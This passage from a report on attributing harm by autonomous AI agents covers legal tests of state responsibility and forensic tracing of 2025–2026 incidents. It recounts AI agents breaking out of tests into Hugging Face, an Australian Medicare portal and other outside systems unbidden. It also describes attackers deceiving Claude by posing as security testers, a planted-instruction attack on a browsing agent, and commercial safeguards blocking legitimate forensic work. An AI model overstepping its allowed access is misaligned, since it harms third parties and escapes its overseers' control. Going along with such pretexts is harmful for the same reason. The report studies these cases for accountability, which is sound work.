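# Attributing Harm by Autonomous AI Agents to Operators and States

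## What attribution means when an AI agent does the damage

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a harmful act. *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* (Broeders, De Busser and Pawlak, 2020) defines it broadly as assigning responsibility for a cyber activity to a specific actor on the available evidence, including forensic work, intelligence and the political context. Investigators have done this for decades with criminals, soldiers and spies, and international lawyers have argued for just as long about when a state must answer for what those people did. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to carry out computer break-ins largely on their own, some of which nobody had requested. Investigators and lawyers still have to ask who is responsible and whether a state is, but it is less clear what would count as an answer.

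An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own sequence of actions. For example, an agent told to "find the cheapest freight rates" might search, log in to websites, write scripts and try something else when a script fails. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, the provider is the company that hosts the model and logs the agent's calls to it, and the operator is the person or body that deploys the agent and sets its task.

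Suppose a freight broker in Chile deploys an agent to collect shipping prices. The model comes from a French developer and is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone can run it. The broker pays a firm in Singapore to host it. The agent reaches the login page of a port authority in Kenya, guesses an administrator's password, copies the price list, then corrupts the booking database. The developer, provider and operator are in three different countries, and the victim is in a fourth.

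In a different case, an American laboratory trains a model, hosts it in its own data centre and sets it a hacking exercise, and the agent gets out of the test environment and into the same database. Here one company fills all three roles. The port's engineers would see much the same thing in both cases, a few odd logins and a broken database.

The host state is the state from whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the agent runs. In the laboratory's case, that is clearly the United States. In the broker's case, it is Chile if the agent's program runs on a machine in Santiago, though Singapore arguably qualifies too, because the model's computation happens there.

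### Three questions, three kinds of attribution

The port authority and its government will want to know which system got in, who ran it, and which state, if any, is legally responsible for it. Lin's Hoover Institution essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* makes a similar distinction for human hackers, separating attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible.

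Lin's invented case shows how tracing an attack to a machine, a person and a responsible party can give three very different answers. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George is controlling her computer from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with an old friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. They never discussed hacking, but the friend mentioned having problems with something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco. Forensic work might lead from Karen's computer to George's, and with luck to George, but investigators can't determine from log files whether the dinner makes Russia responsible. Lin argues that the kind of attribution needed depends on what the decision-maker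 wants to do. An engineer who only needs to block the traffic can stop at Karen's computer, while a prosecutor needs to identify George.

The Dutch government defined three kinds of attribution in a 2019 letter, which appears in *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, published online by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Technical attribution is the factual investigation into the possible perpetrators and how certain the investigators are. Political attribution is a policy decision to ascribe a cyber operation to an actor, publicly or not, and need not have legal consequences. Legal attribution is the victim state's decision to ascribe an act or omission to a specific state in order to hold that state responsible for breaking international law.

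These three kinds of attribution match the three questions well but not perfectly. Technical attribution identifies the system that acted and often the accounts and people behind it. Political attribution is a government's choice to name whoever it believes ran the system, and under the Dutch text that can be a private actor. Legal attribution concerns only states.

Any of the three can be settled while the others stay open. In the port example, if the logs lead conclusively to the Chilean broker, the technical work is finished, but there may be no state to blame. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001 to codify when a state has committed a wrongful act, the conduct of private persons is not automatically the conduct of the state. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with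 commentaries* (2001) gives the text and the Commission's explanation of it.

A government can also name a culprit without proving anything in public. The Netherlands holds that a state need not disclose its evidence when it attributes an operation, and Canada takes the same position in a statement reproduced by CCDCOE. But naming a culprit has little legal force on its own. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), by a joint group of Chinese and European lawyers, points out that political attribution by itself cannot justify countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state comply, and they require a wrongful act that is legally attributable to that state.

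A state can be legally responsible for damage even when nobody has established who caused it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters struck British warships. The court never settled who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned no one. The modern duty of due diligence grew largely out of that judgment. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop others using its territory to harm other states. Who did the damage matters much more when the state is accused of carrying out the act itself. The International Law Commission's commentary cites an Iran-United States tribunal that required a claimant to identify the actors, and their association with the state, "with reasonable certainty".

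### The two elements of a wrongful act

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

Both conditions have to hold. If the Chilean navy had deployed the agent, the break-in would very probably count as Chile's conduct, but Kenya would still have to identify an obligation that Chile broke. The most likely one is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post by the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, gives the two usual grounds for finding a violation: infringement of territorial integrity, or interference with inherently governmental functions. Whether a corrupted booking database at a public port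 amounts to either is open to argument. Some states doubt that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, though the Netherlands holds that it is.

In the private broker's case, the claim would fail at the first condition unless Chile had directed or controlled the operation closely enough to meet the test that the International Court of Justice calls "effective control".

Article 2 does not mention damage or intent. According to the commentary, a particular obligation may require one or the other (genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group), but no general rule does. If the obligation does not specify a state of mind, only the state's act matters. The law therefore seems well suited to software that has no intentions a court could recognise.

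However, under the commentary, an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a human ...". The jurists who wrote the commentary in 2001 meant that a state is an abstraction and acts only through people. They were not considering software that picks its own targets, and lawyers now disagree about how this requirement applies to it. Chen and colleagues warn that systems running with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats attribution as straightforward whenever a state's own organ fields the system, regardless of whether a person or software carried out the individual action.

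### Liability under national law

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that wrongs another must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, and if it does not, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures. Under national law, the port authority could sue the broker or the hosting firm for its losses, and a prosecutor in Kenya or Chile could charge a person with hacking, but neither case would produce a finding against a state. A finding under one system also does not decide the question under the other. A state cannot excuse a wrongful act by showing that its own law allowed it (Article 3), and an act that breaks a state's own law does not breach international law for that reason alone.

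Civil law has worked fairly well so far, at least in principle. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm caused by AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) summarises it as finding that existing principles are sufficient and that an AI system cannot itself be liable because it has no legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the taskforce left open how the law applies to agents that work autonomously through many steps, and to damage to which several AI systems in a supply chain contributed. The broker's agent is a clear example of the first case.

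Criminal law is harder to apply. According to Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. After several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations, some legal experts told the Associated Press that any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, since the agents had acted autonomously and nothing suggested that anyone had designed them to hack. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), also quotes FBI director Kash Patel telling Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime.

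Under Article 2, if a state's own agency had run the AI agent that wrecked the port's database, the state might owe Kenya compensation even if no court could convict an individual.

### What agents change

In Lin's account, investigators begin attribution by asking whether a computer problem was an accident or foul play. They mostly set accidents aside, and attribution proper is the search for whoever was behind the foul play. AI agents undermine this first step because an agent can guess passwords and copy files, which any investigator would class as foul play, without anyone intending it.

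Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, give some homely cases. A company tells its agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. A browsing agent reads a malicious instruction that a stranger has planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. In cases like these Lin's middle category, the person at the keyboard who set the intrusion going, has nobody in it. The question Chocron and colleagues put in its place is which operator is responsible for deploying the agent. That is a fair substitute, but it is a different fact, and to know who deployed an agent is not to know that they wanted what it did. (Sometimes they did. The same paper deals at length with operators who use agents for fraud and intrusion, and there the agent is closer to an ordinary tool.)

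The lack of a human decision could matter more between states. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) observe that the norms states have developed for cyberspace rest on the assumption that actions originate in human intent, whereas automated defences can now escalate on their own by blocking or rerouting traffic in ways that affect another country. Van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI mounting an operation inside another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. According to the post, the incidents disclosed up to October 2026 had arisen between companies or between companies and governments, and had not yet become disputes between states.

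Scale is another difference. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had about 1.5 million agent accounts within days. The security firm Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the accounts had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 accounts each. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) concludes from this case that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when machines act in bulk for a small number of people.

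The 1.5 million in that ratio is a count of accounts, and the number of working agents behind them is unknown. Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, a simple loop could register accounts by the million, and people could post as agents. This arguably makes attribution harder. A victim who sees a thousand separate accounts may be facing one person, and the accounts may not be under their owners' control. The exposed data included the tokens that agents used to prove their identity, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone holding a token could act as somebody else's agent.

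The evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim has the traffic, the source addresses and any accounts the agent used, but none of this identifies the provider or the customer. The provider has a log of every model call, linked to a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent did outside its systems and cannot quickly find the right session among all those running at once. Chocron and colleagues cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. While Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack, OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out, separately noticed something wrong in one of its own tests. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were combined.

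Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers leave the same gap, and that investigators can close it case by case with subpoenas and patience. They worry that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them one at a time. Even a successful search of the logs yields only an account, which, like an internet address, does not identify a person. In the port case the logs are also in Singapore, so Kenya would need help from a foreign company and perhaps a foreign court. If the broker had downloaded the French model and run it on its own machines, there would be no provider and no such logs. Chocron and colleagues' method does not cover agents of that kind.

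Engineers, lawyers and governments have proposed several ways of deciding who answers, and some of them are compatible:

- Investigators can trace agents much as they trace human hackers, by combining forensic evidence with intelligence and stating how confident they are in the result.
- Agents should carry an identifier, a credential that links each one to its operator and that others can check.
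- A state answers for what an agent does whenever one of the state's own bodies deployed it, even if nobody ordered the particular act.
- A state answers for a private operator's agent only if it had enough control over the operation, and lawyers disagree about how much is enough.
- The host state must take reasonable steps to stop agents on its territory from harming other states, whoever runs them.
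- The companies that develop, host and deploy agents, together with the people who use them, should answer first, under national law.

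## The incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how each was traced

Most of the evidence on how well AI agents can be traced comes from six incidents between September 2025 and November 2026. In three of them, attackers used agents to break into other people's systems. In the other three, an AI company's own agents got into outside systems during a task or test, without anyone at the company asking them to. Investigators have identified the operators in all the accidental cases. In the deliberate cases, they have identified some accounts, a workspace or a server, and have at best an informed judgement about the people behind them.

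### Attacks that somebody ordered

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to exploitation, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests.

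Anthropic named none of the victims, so the public doesn't know what they saw or whether they noticed anything before the company contacted them. As the provider, Anthropic could see the attackers' use of Claude across all the targets. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. But its account records didn't show which government, if any, the account holders worked for.

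SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the attacks with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Intelligence analysts use such confidence levels to indicate how well the evidence supports a judgement. Anthropic's report does not give its evidence of Chinese sponsorship. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, described some of it in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He pointed to overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and to targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not share.

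The office hours and the holiday are weak evidence. Many people who don't work for a government keep office hours, and someone who wanted to look Chinese could easily observe a Chinese holiday. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their machines, that help others recognise the same attacker.

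This omission drew most of the criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a UK security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who made the same complaint and added that there was no "attribution hint" either. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) compares the report with the detailed indicators that the US government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts had recently published for a different Chinese espionage campaign. Without such indicators, Murray noted, other organisations could not tell whether the same attackers had hit them too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have been a reasonable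 way to help defenders, but it left the public with a conclusion and a partial summary of the reasons for it.

According to CyberScoop, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought that parts of the operation did not fit a Chinese espionage group well, because such a group would have its own private models and would know that a large American AI company was likely to catch it. Her explanation was that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. This is consistent with the attribution, but it adds a motive for which nobody has offered separate evidence. A careless group, or one with weaker ties to the Chinese state, would explain the choice of Claude about as well.

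Investigators made less progress in tracing an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The main public account comes from Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, which published its findings on 12 August. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a summary by the security vendor Tenable, dates the campaign to 1–4 July and counts 12 waves of attack. The agents started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

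Dream told Reuters that it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" and reconstructed the campaign from that, not through an AI provider. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the company declined to share the data or name the government concerned. The *Financial Times* identified the targets as Taiwanese, and the next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a statement about AI-assisted attacks on its agencies in July.

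The ministry said its own monitoring units had detected an "abnormal attack" in July, a national cybersecurity institute had issued alerts from 20 July, and investigators had established the sources, methods and scope. But it described the source only as "overseas", and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* confirms that the ministry would not disclose where the attacks came from. Taiwan is usually willing to name China. In January, its National Security Bureau had said that Chinese cyberattacks on key infrastructure averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the ministry lacked the evidence to name China this time or had it and chose not to.

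OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that Dream described a Chinese-language operator and did not attribute the attack to any specific actor or group. Others were quicker to name a country. OODA Loop's own headline calls the hacker "China-linked". Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, repeats the *Financial Times*'s phrase "suspected Chinese hackers", and Tenable refers to a suspected China-linked operator. The suspicion may well be correct, given who usually attacks Taiwan, but the operator's language is weak evidence for it, because many people outside China write Chinese, including nearly everyone in Taiwan.

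The accounts also disagree on what happened. Dream presented the operation as autonomous, while the ministry described a mix of manual work and agents. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the campaign moved into a nuclear safety agency, whereas Reuters reports that the agents scanned that agency for vulnerabilities, which is much less serious. Nobody has publicly established which model the agents ran on, so it isn't clear whether any provider has logs of the campaign.

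The third deliberate case came to light because of an unprotected server. On 16 November 2026 Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which covers a hacking system its researchers call "exploit_agent". The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update repaired, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it at computers whose owners have not yet updated. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe this is the first attack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion.

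Google's researchers found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached. Otto does not report what the French organisations noticed.

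The attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code. One, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter API keys (the password-like strings that let a program use an online service) there instead of in a chat. Google named no group or state, more likely because the comments were its only evidence than because of a general policy against naming countries. In the same report, it linked another attack framework to a group with ties to China. People write Russian in many countries besides Russia, and anyone can paste in code that somebody else commented.

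The system used both leading commercial models and models that ran on the attackers' own hardware, so one or more AI providers may have logs of part of the campaign.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the most detailed example of how a victim's evidence and an operator's evidence fit together. Over the weekend of 11–12 July, an unknown agent ran code on the company's data-processing machines, collected passwords and keys, and spread into several internal clusters. Staff detected the intrusion early the following week, and Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

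By then the company knew a great deal about the break-in. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and it had used AI to reconstruct the sequence and list the stolen credentials in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

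The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with certain safeguards deliberately switched off. Hugging Face had not known who the attacker was or which model was involved. It had reasonably inferred from thousands of hostile actions that a hostile person was responsible, but there was no such person. It had also suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both guesses were sensible but wrong.

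According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the intrusion. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems, which they connected with a hacking evaluation but not with Hugging Face. The next day they looked through files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping their material, and found Hugging Face credentials.

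OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the breach, so the credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that the unknown attacker had taken. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Either company could have misread its own evidence. For instance, an OpenAI hostname in Hugging Face's logs might have meant that an outside attacker had passed through OpenAI's network. The match between the two sets of evidence made such a mistake very unlikely.

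OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, eight days after the compromise ended and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. It also conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the earlier signals.

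The Australian case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern time (still 18 June in Greenwich, so both dates appear in the press), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

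Services Australia apparently did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it later, in a review of billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox for vulnerability tips from the public. Agency staff opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

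The source of the incident was never in doubt because OpenAI reported it, but questions remain about what its agent did. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read portions of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Services Australia could confirm the vulnerability independently. To check that OpenAI's list was complete, it would need OpenAI's records or good logs of its own from June.

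The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ordered it either. The commentary also points out that Australia would have assumed the act was deliberate if the company had been Russian or Chinese. That seems right, and it means an admission like OpenAI's is useful only to the extent that the recipient believes it. An identical email from a Chinese laboratory would have settled who ran the agent, but the Australians would still have argued about whether the intrusion was an accident.

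Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four accidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. UK government testers separately reported another incident.

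Anthropic had trained, hosted and deployed the agents, so its own logs were enough to identify the operator once someone checked them. The Lowy Institute describes an attack on a third party's infrastructure that Anthropic caught in August. The attack went on for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds. During those hours, Anthropic already had evidence it could have used to stop the attack and tell the victim whom to call.

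### How far each investigation got

| Incident | First to notice | Deciding evidence and who held it | Time until someone named the operator | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, September 2025 | Anthropic | Accounts and usage logs, held by Anthropic | About two months from detection to public naming of a Chinese state-sponsored group | The people behind the accounts; the undisclosed evidence of state sponsorship |
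| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | Records of agent runs, held by OpenAI | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency | Whether OpenAI's account of what the agent did is complete |
| Taiwanese government, 1–4 July 2026 | Taiwan's ministry or Dream (accounts differ) | The agents' workspace, held by Dream; the ministry's own findings | No name so far | Operator, sponsor and model |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Matching credentials, split between Hugging Face and OpenAI | Eight days from the end of the compromise to public admission | Nothing important about who ran the agents |
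| Claude models in tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Anthropic, in the August case | Test logs, held by Anthropic | As soon as Anthropic checked its logs | Whether any victim could have traced the agents alone |
| "exploit_agent", reported 16 November 2026 | Google | An exposed server, found by Google | No name so far | Operator, any state link, number of successful break-ins |

The companies that report deliberate attacks tend to stress how little humans did in them. Anthropic, Dream and Google each described its case as a first of some kind for autonomy, but all three sell security products or AI models, so their emphasis deserves some scepticism. The degree of autonomy matters less for attribution than the headlines suggest, because in each case a person decided to attack, and that person is as much worth finding as any earlier hacker. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework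 around the model in the Claude Code operation, and that this was the hardest part. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep said of the Taiwanese case that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. Even the fully automated "exploit_agent" came with written instructions for its human user.

Investigators got the evidence in these cases largely because the attackers had been careless. One group ran its campaign through a closely watched American provider, another let a security company get hold of its agents' workspace, and a third left its server open. A more careful attacker, with an open-weight model and a locked server, would have left much less evidence. Only the Claude Code campaign has been publicly attributed to a state, and a company made that attribution. Anthropic's logs showed the targets and the attackers' working hours, but the most specific link to China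 was the campaign's resemblance to groups that analysts had been following since before anyone used agents in this way.

Attribution in the accidental cases depended on the operator's admission. Hugging Face had a long log and a capable team but still didn't know the operator's name when it went public. Services Australia didn't know there was anything to investigate. The operators also controlled the timing. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found within a day, but by then Hugging Face had already gone public and called in law enforcement. The Australian government, which had made no inquiries, heard nothing for four weeks after OpenAI documented the breach. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay, but only it was in a position to decide how long to wait.

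Accidents can be hard to trace. These three are recorded as accidents because the companies responsible said so. If an operator keeps quiet or never finds out, its accident is recorded as an attack by an unknown party, and some of the unexplained intrusions of 2026 may be such accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed logs and have security teams that can search billions of runs. The freight broker in the port example has neither, and could easily keep collecting shipping prices without ever learning what its agent did in Kenya.

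## Tracing an agent by forensics and intelligence judgement

The case for tracing AI agents with the methods investigators already use on human hackers is fairly simple. An agent runs on machines that somebody rented or broke into, calls a model that somebody pays for or has installed, and works towards a goal that somebody set. All of this leaves evidence, and an agent often leaves more of it than a person would.

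Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a judgement that comes in degrees, and they reject the common idea that investigators either solve a case or fail completely. They describe three levels of attribution. On the technical level, investigators establish how the intruder got in and what the intruder did. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what sort of attacker could have mounted the operation. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Log files can show how an intruder entered a network but not the motive, so a conclusion about a sponsor rests on more assumptions than the forensic findings beneath it.

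Rid and Buchanan also argue that the quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. Governments spend more on the investigation when the damage is greater. In the port example, Kenya might reasonably decide that a corrupted booking database isn't worth a long one.

### From the victim's logs to a sponsor

An investigation usually starts with the victim's records of what the intruder did. Agents make this work easier because they take thousands of small actions, many of which leave a trace. Hugging Face ran AI agents over its whole log of the July 2026 intrusion, and they rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from decoy activity. Intruding agents can also be clumsy. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the 2025 Claude Code campaign as error-prone and noisy. But a long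 log mostly shows how an intrusion was carried out, and Hugging Face's did not reveal the operator.

Investigators then look at the machines the intruder worked from. Attackers reuse servers and domain names to save money, which lets analysts connect one break-in with another. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they cited the officers' use of particular domain name servers. Rented servers are especially useful to investigators because the rental company may hold registration details. The agents at Hugging Face left less such evidence because they worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, controlled the operation through public services, and kept moving.

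Other agents have revealed their operators. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that a Chinese-speaking hacker had run an agent on the DeepSeek model and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server from the hacker's home directory instead of an isolated folder, exposing the hacker's whole workspace, including target lists, command history, API keys and the agent's session logs. The hacker had been fairly careful until then, for example by emptying directories after use. A person could have made the same mistake, but Unit 42 argues that the agent's autonomy produced evidence that manual work would not have left.

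Agents remove more evidence from code and working habits than from other sources. Investigators could be fairly sure that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a later spying tool, Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not publicly available. The Chinese officers' malware checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, inferred that the makers of one spying tool spoke Spanish partly from slang in its file names and encryption keys. An agent can work at any hour, and the code it writes has the model's style rather than its operator's.

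That style is sometimes recognisable. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to develop an attack on a two-factor login system. The attack script had tutorial-like notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These features were good evidence that a model had helped, but very weak evidence of who had used it, since anyone using a similar model might get similar code.

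Agents also make it easier for one group to look like several. Uren discusses SilkParasite, a spying group that the security company Bitdefender found using seven different remote-access tools against governments in Central Asia. Two of the tools share a high-level design but differ in programming language and code structure. Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI the same specification twice, but concedes that the similarity is not conclusive. It has only medium confidence that SilkParasite has links to China. Analysts normally link separate attacks to one group by the tools they share, and Uren expects this to get a lot harder.

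Some human habits will remain visible in attacks for as long as people make the decisions. The Claude Code attackers appeared to keep office hours because people had to approve the main steps. An agent that needs no approval would leave no such pattern, or would reveal only when somebody gave it a new task.

The provider of a hosted model may be able to make up for some of this loss, because it has a record of the attacker's requests, often in the attacker's own words. Investigators of earlier hacking cases rarely had anything like it. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test attacks on them. It also saw APT27, a group with ties to China, use Gemini to write software for managing a network of relay devices. A setting in that software passed traffic through three devices in a row, which suggested that the network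 was meant to hide the source of attacks. Google could therefore learn about the group's infrastructure while the group was still building it.

Attackers know that providers keep records. The hacker in Unit 42's case sent requests to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through a third-party proxy, and also told Codex to limit the storage of its responses. As a result, Unit 42 found no Codex conversations on the exposed server. But the setting did not affect OpenAI's safety records. OpenAI had disabled an account that it believes was part of the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it.

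Investigators still have to connect an account to a person. Sign-up details, payments and traces the person left elsewhere years earlier can help. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at CrowdStrike began with the online handle "cpyy", used registration data to connect it to the name Chen Ping, and then found a photo album with a folder labelled "office". The pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Unit 42 placed its hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai partly by studying the hacker's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

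Using an agent does little to hide an attacker's old photographs, but attackers can now access models without giving a real identity. Google describes services that register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and discard the accounts after use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google also found attackers using stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts. A provider that finds the right session may therefore discover that the customer's identity was made up.

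AI agents probably affect secret intelligence less than other sources of evidence, because the people who order and pay for an operation still talk to one another even when software carries it out. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other American bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with forensic data, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. The additional sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. The United States has such resources, but Kenya would probably have to rely on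 what its allies chose to share. If an agent acted without orders, intelligence services would have no order to intercept.

The last step is to decide whether the people behind an attack had a sponsor. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group that worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The US Justice Department seized the group's websites in August 2026. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a startup of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups, one of which overlaps with a group that the US government says China backs. Finding the startup's software on a victim's network would therefore leave at least four candidate groups, possibly with different sponsors.

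Investigators can let prejudice fill gaps in the evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists were behind the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, and assuming without good evidence that Iran had given the orders. Investigators could similarly assume that China was behind an agent because it runs on a Chinese model, though people all over the world use Chinese models.

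### How intelligence services state their confidence

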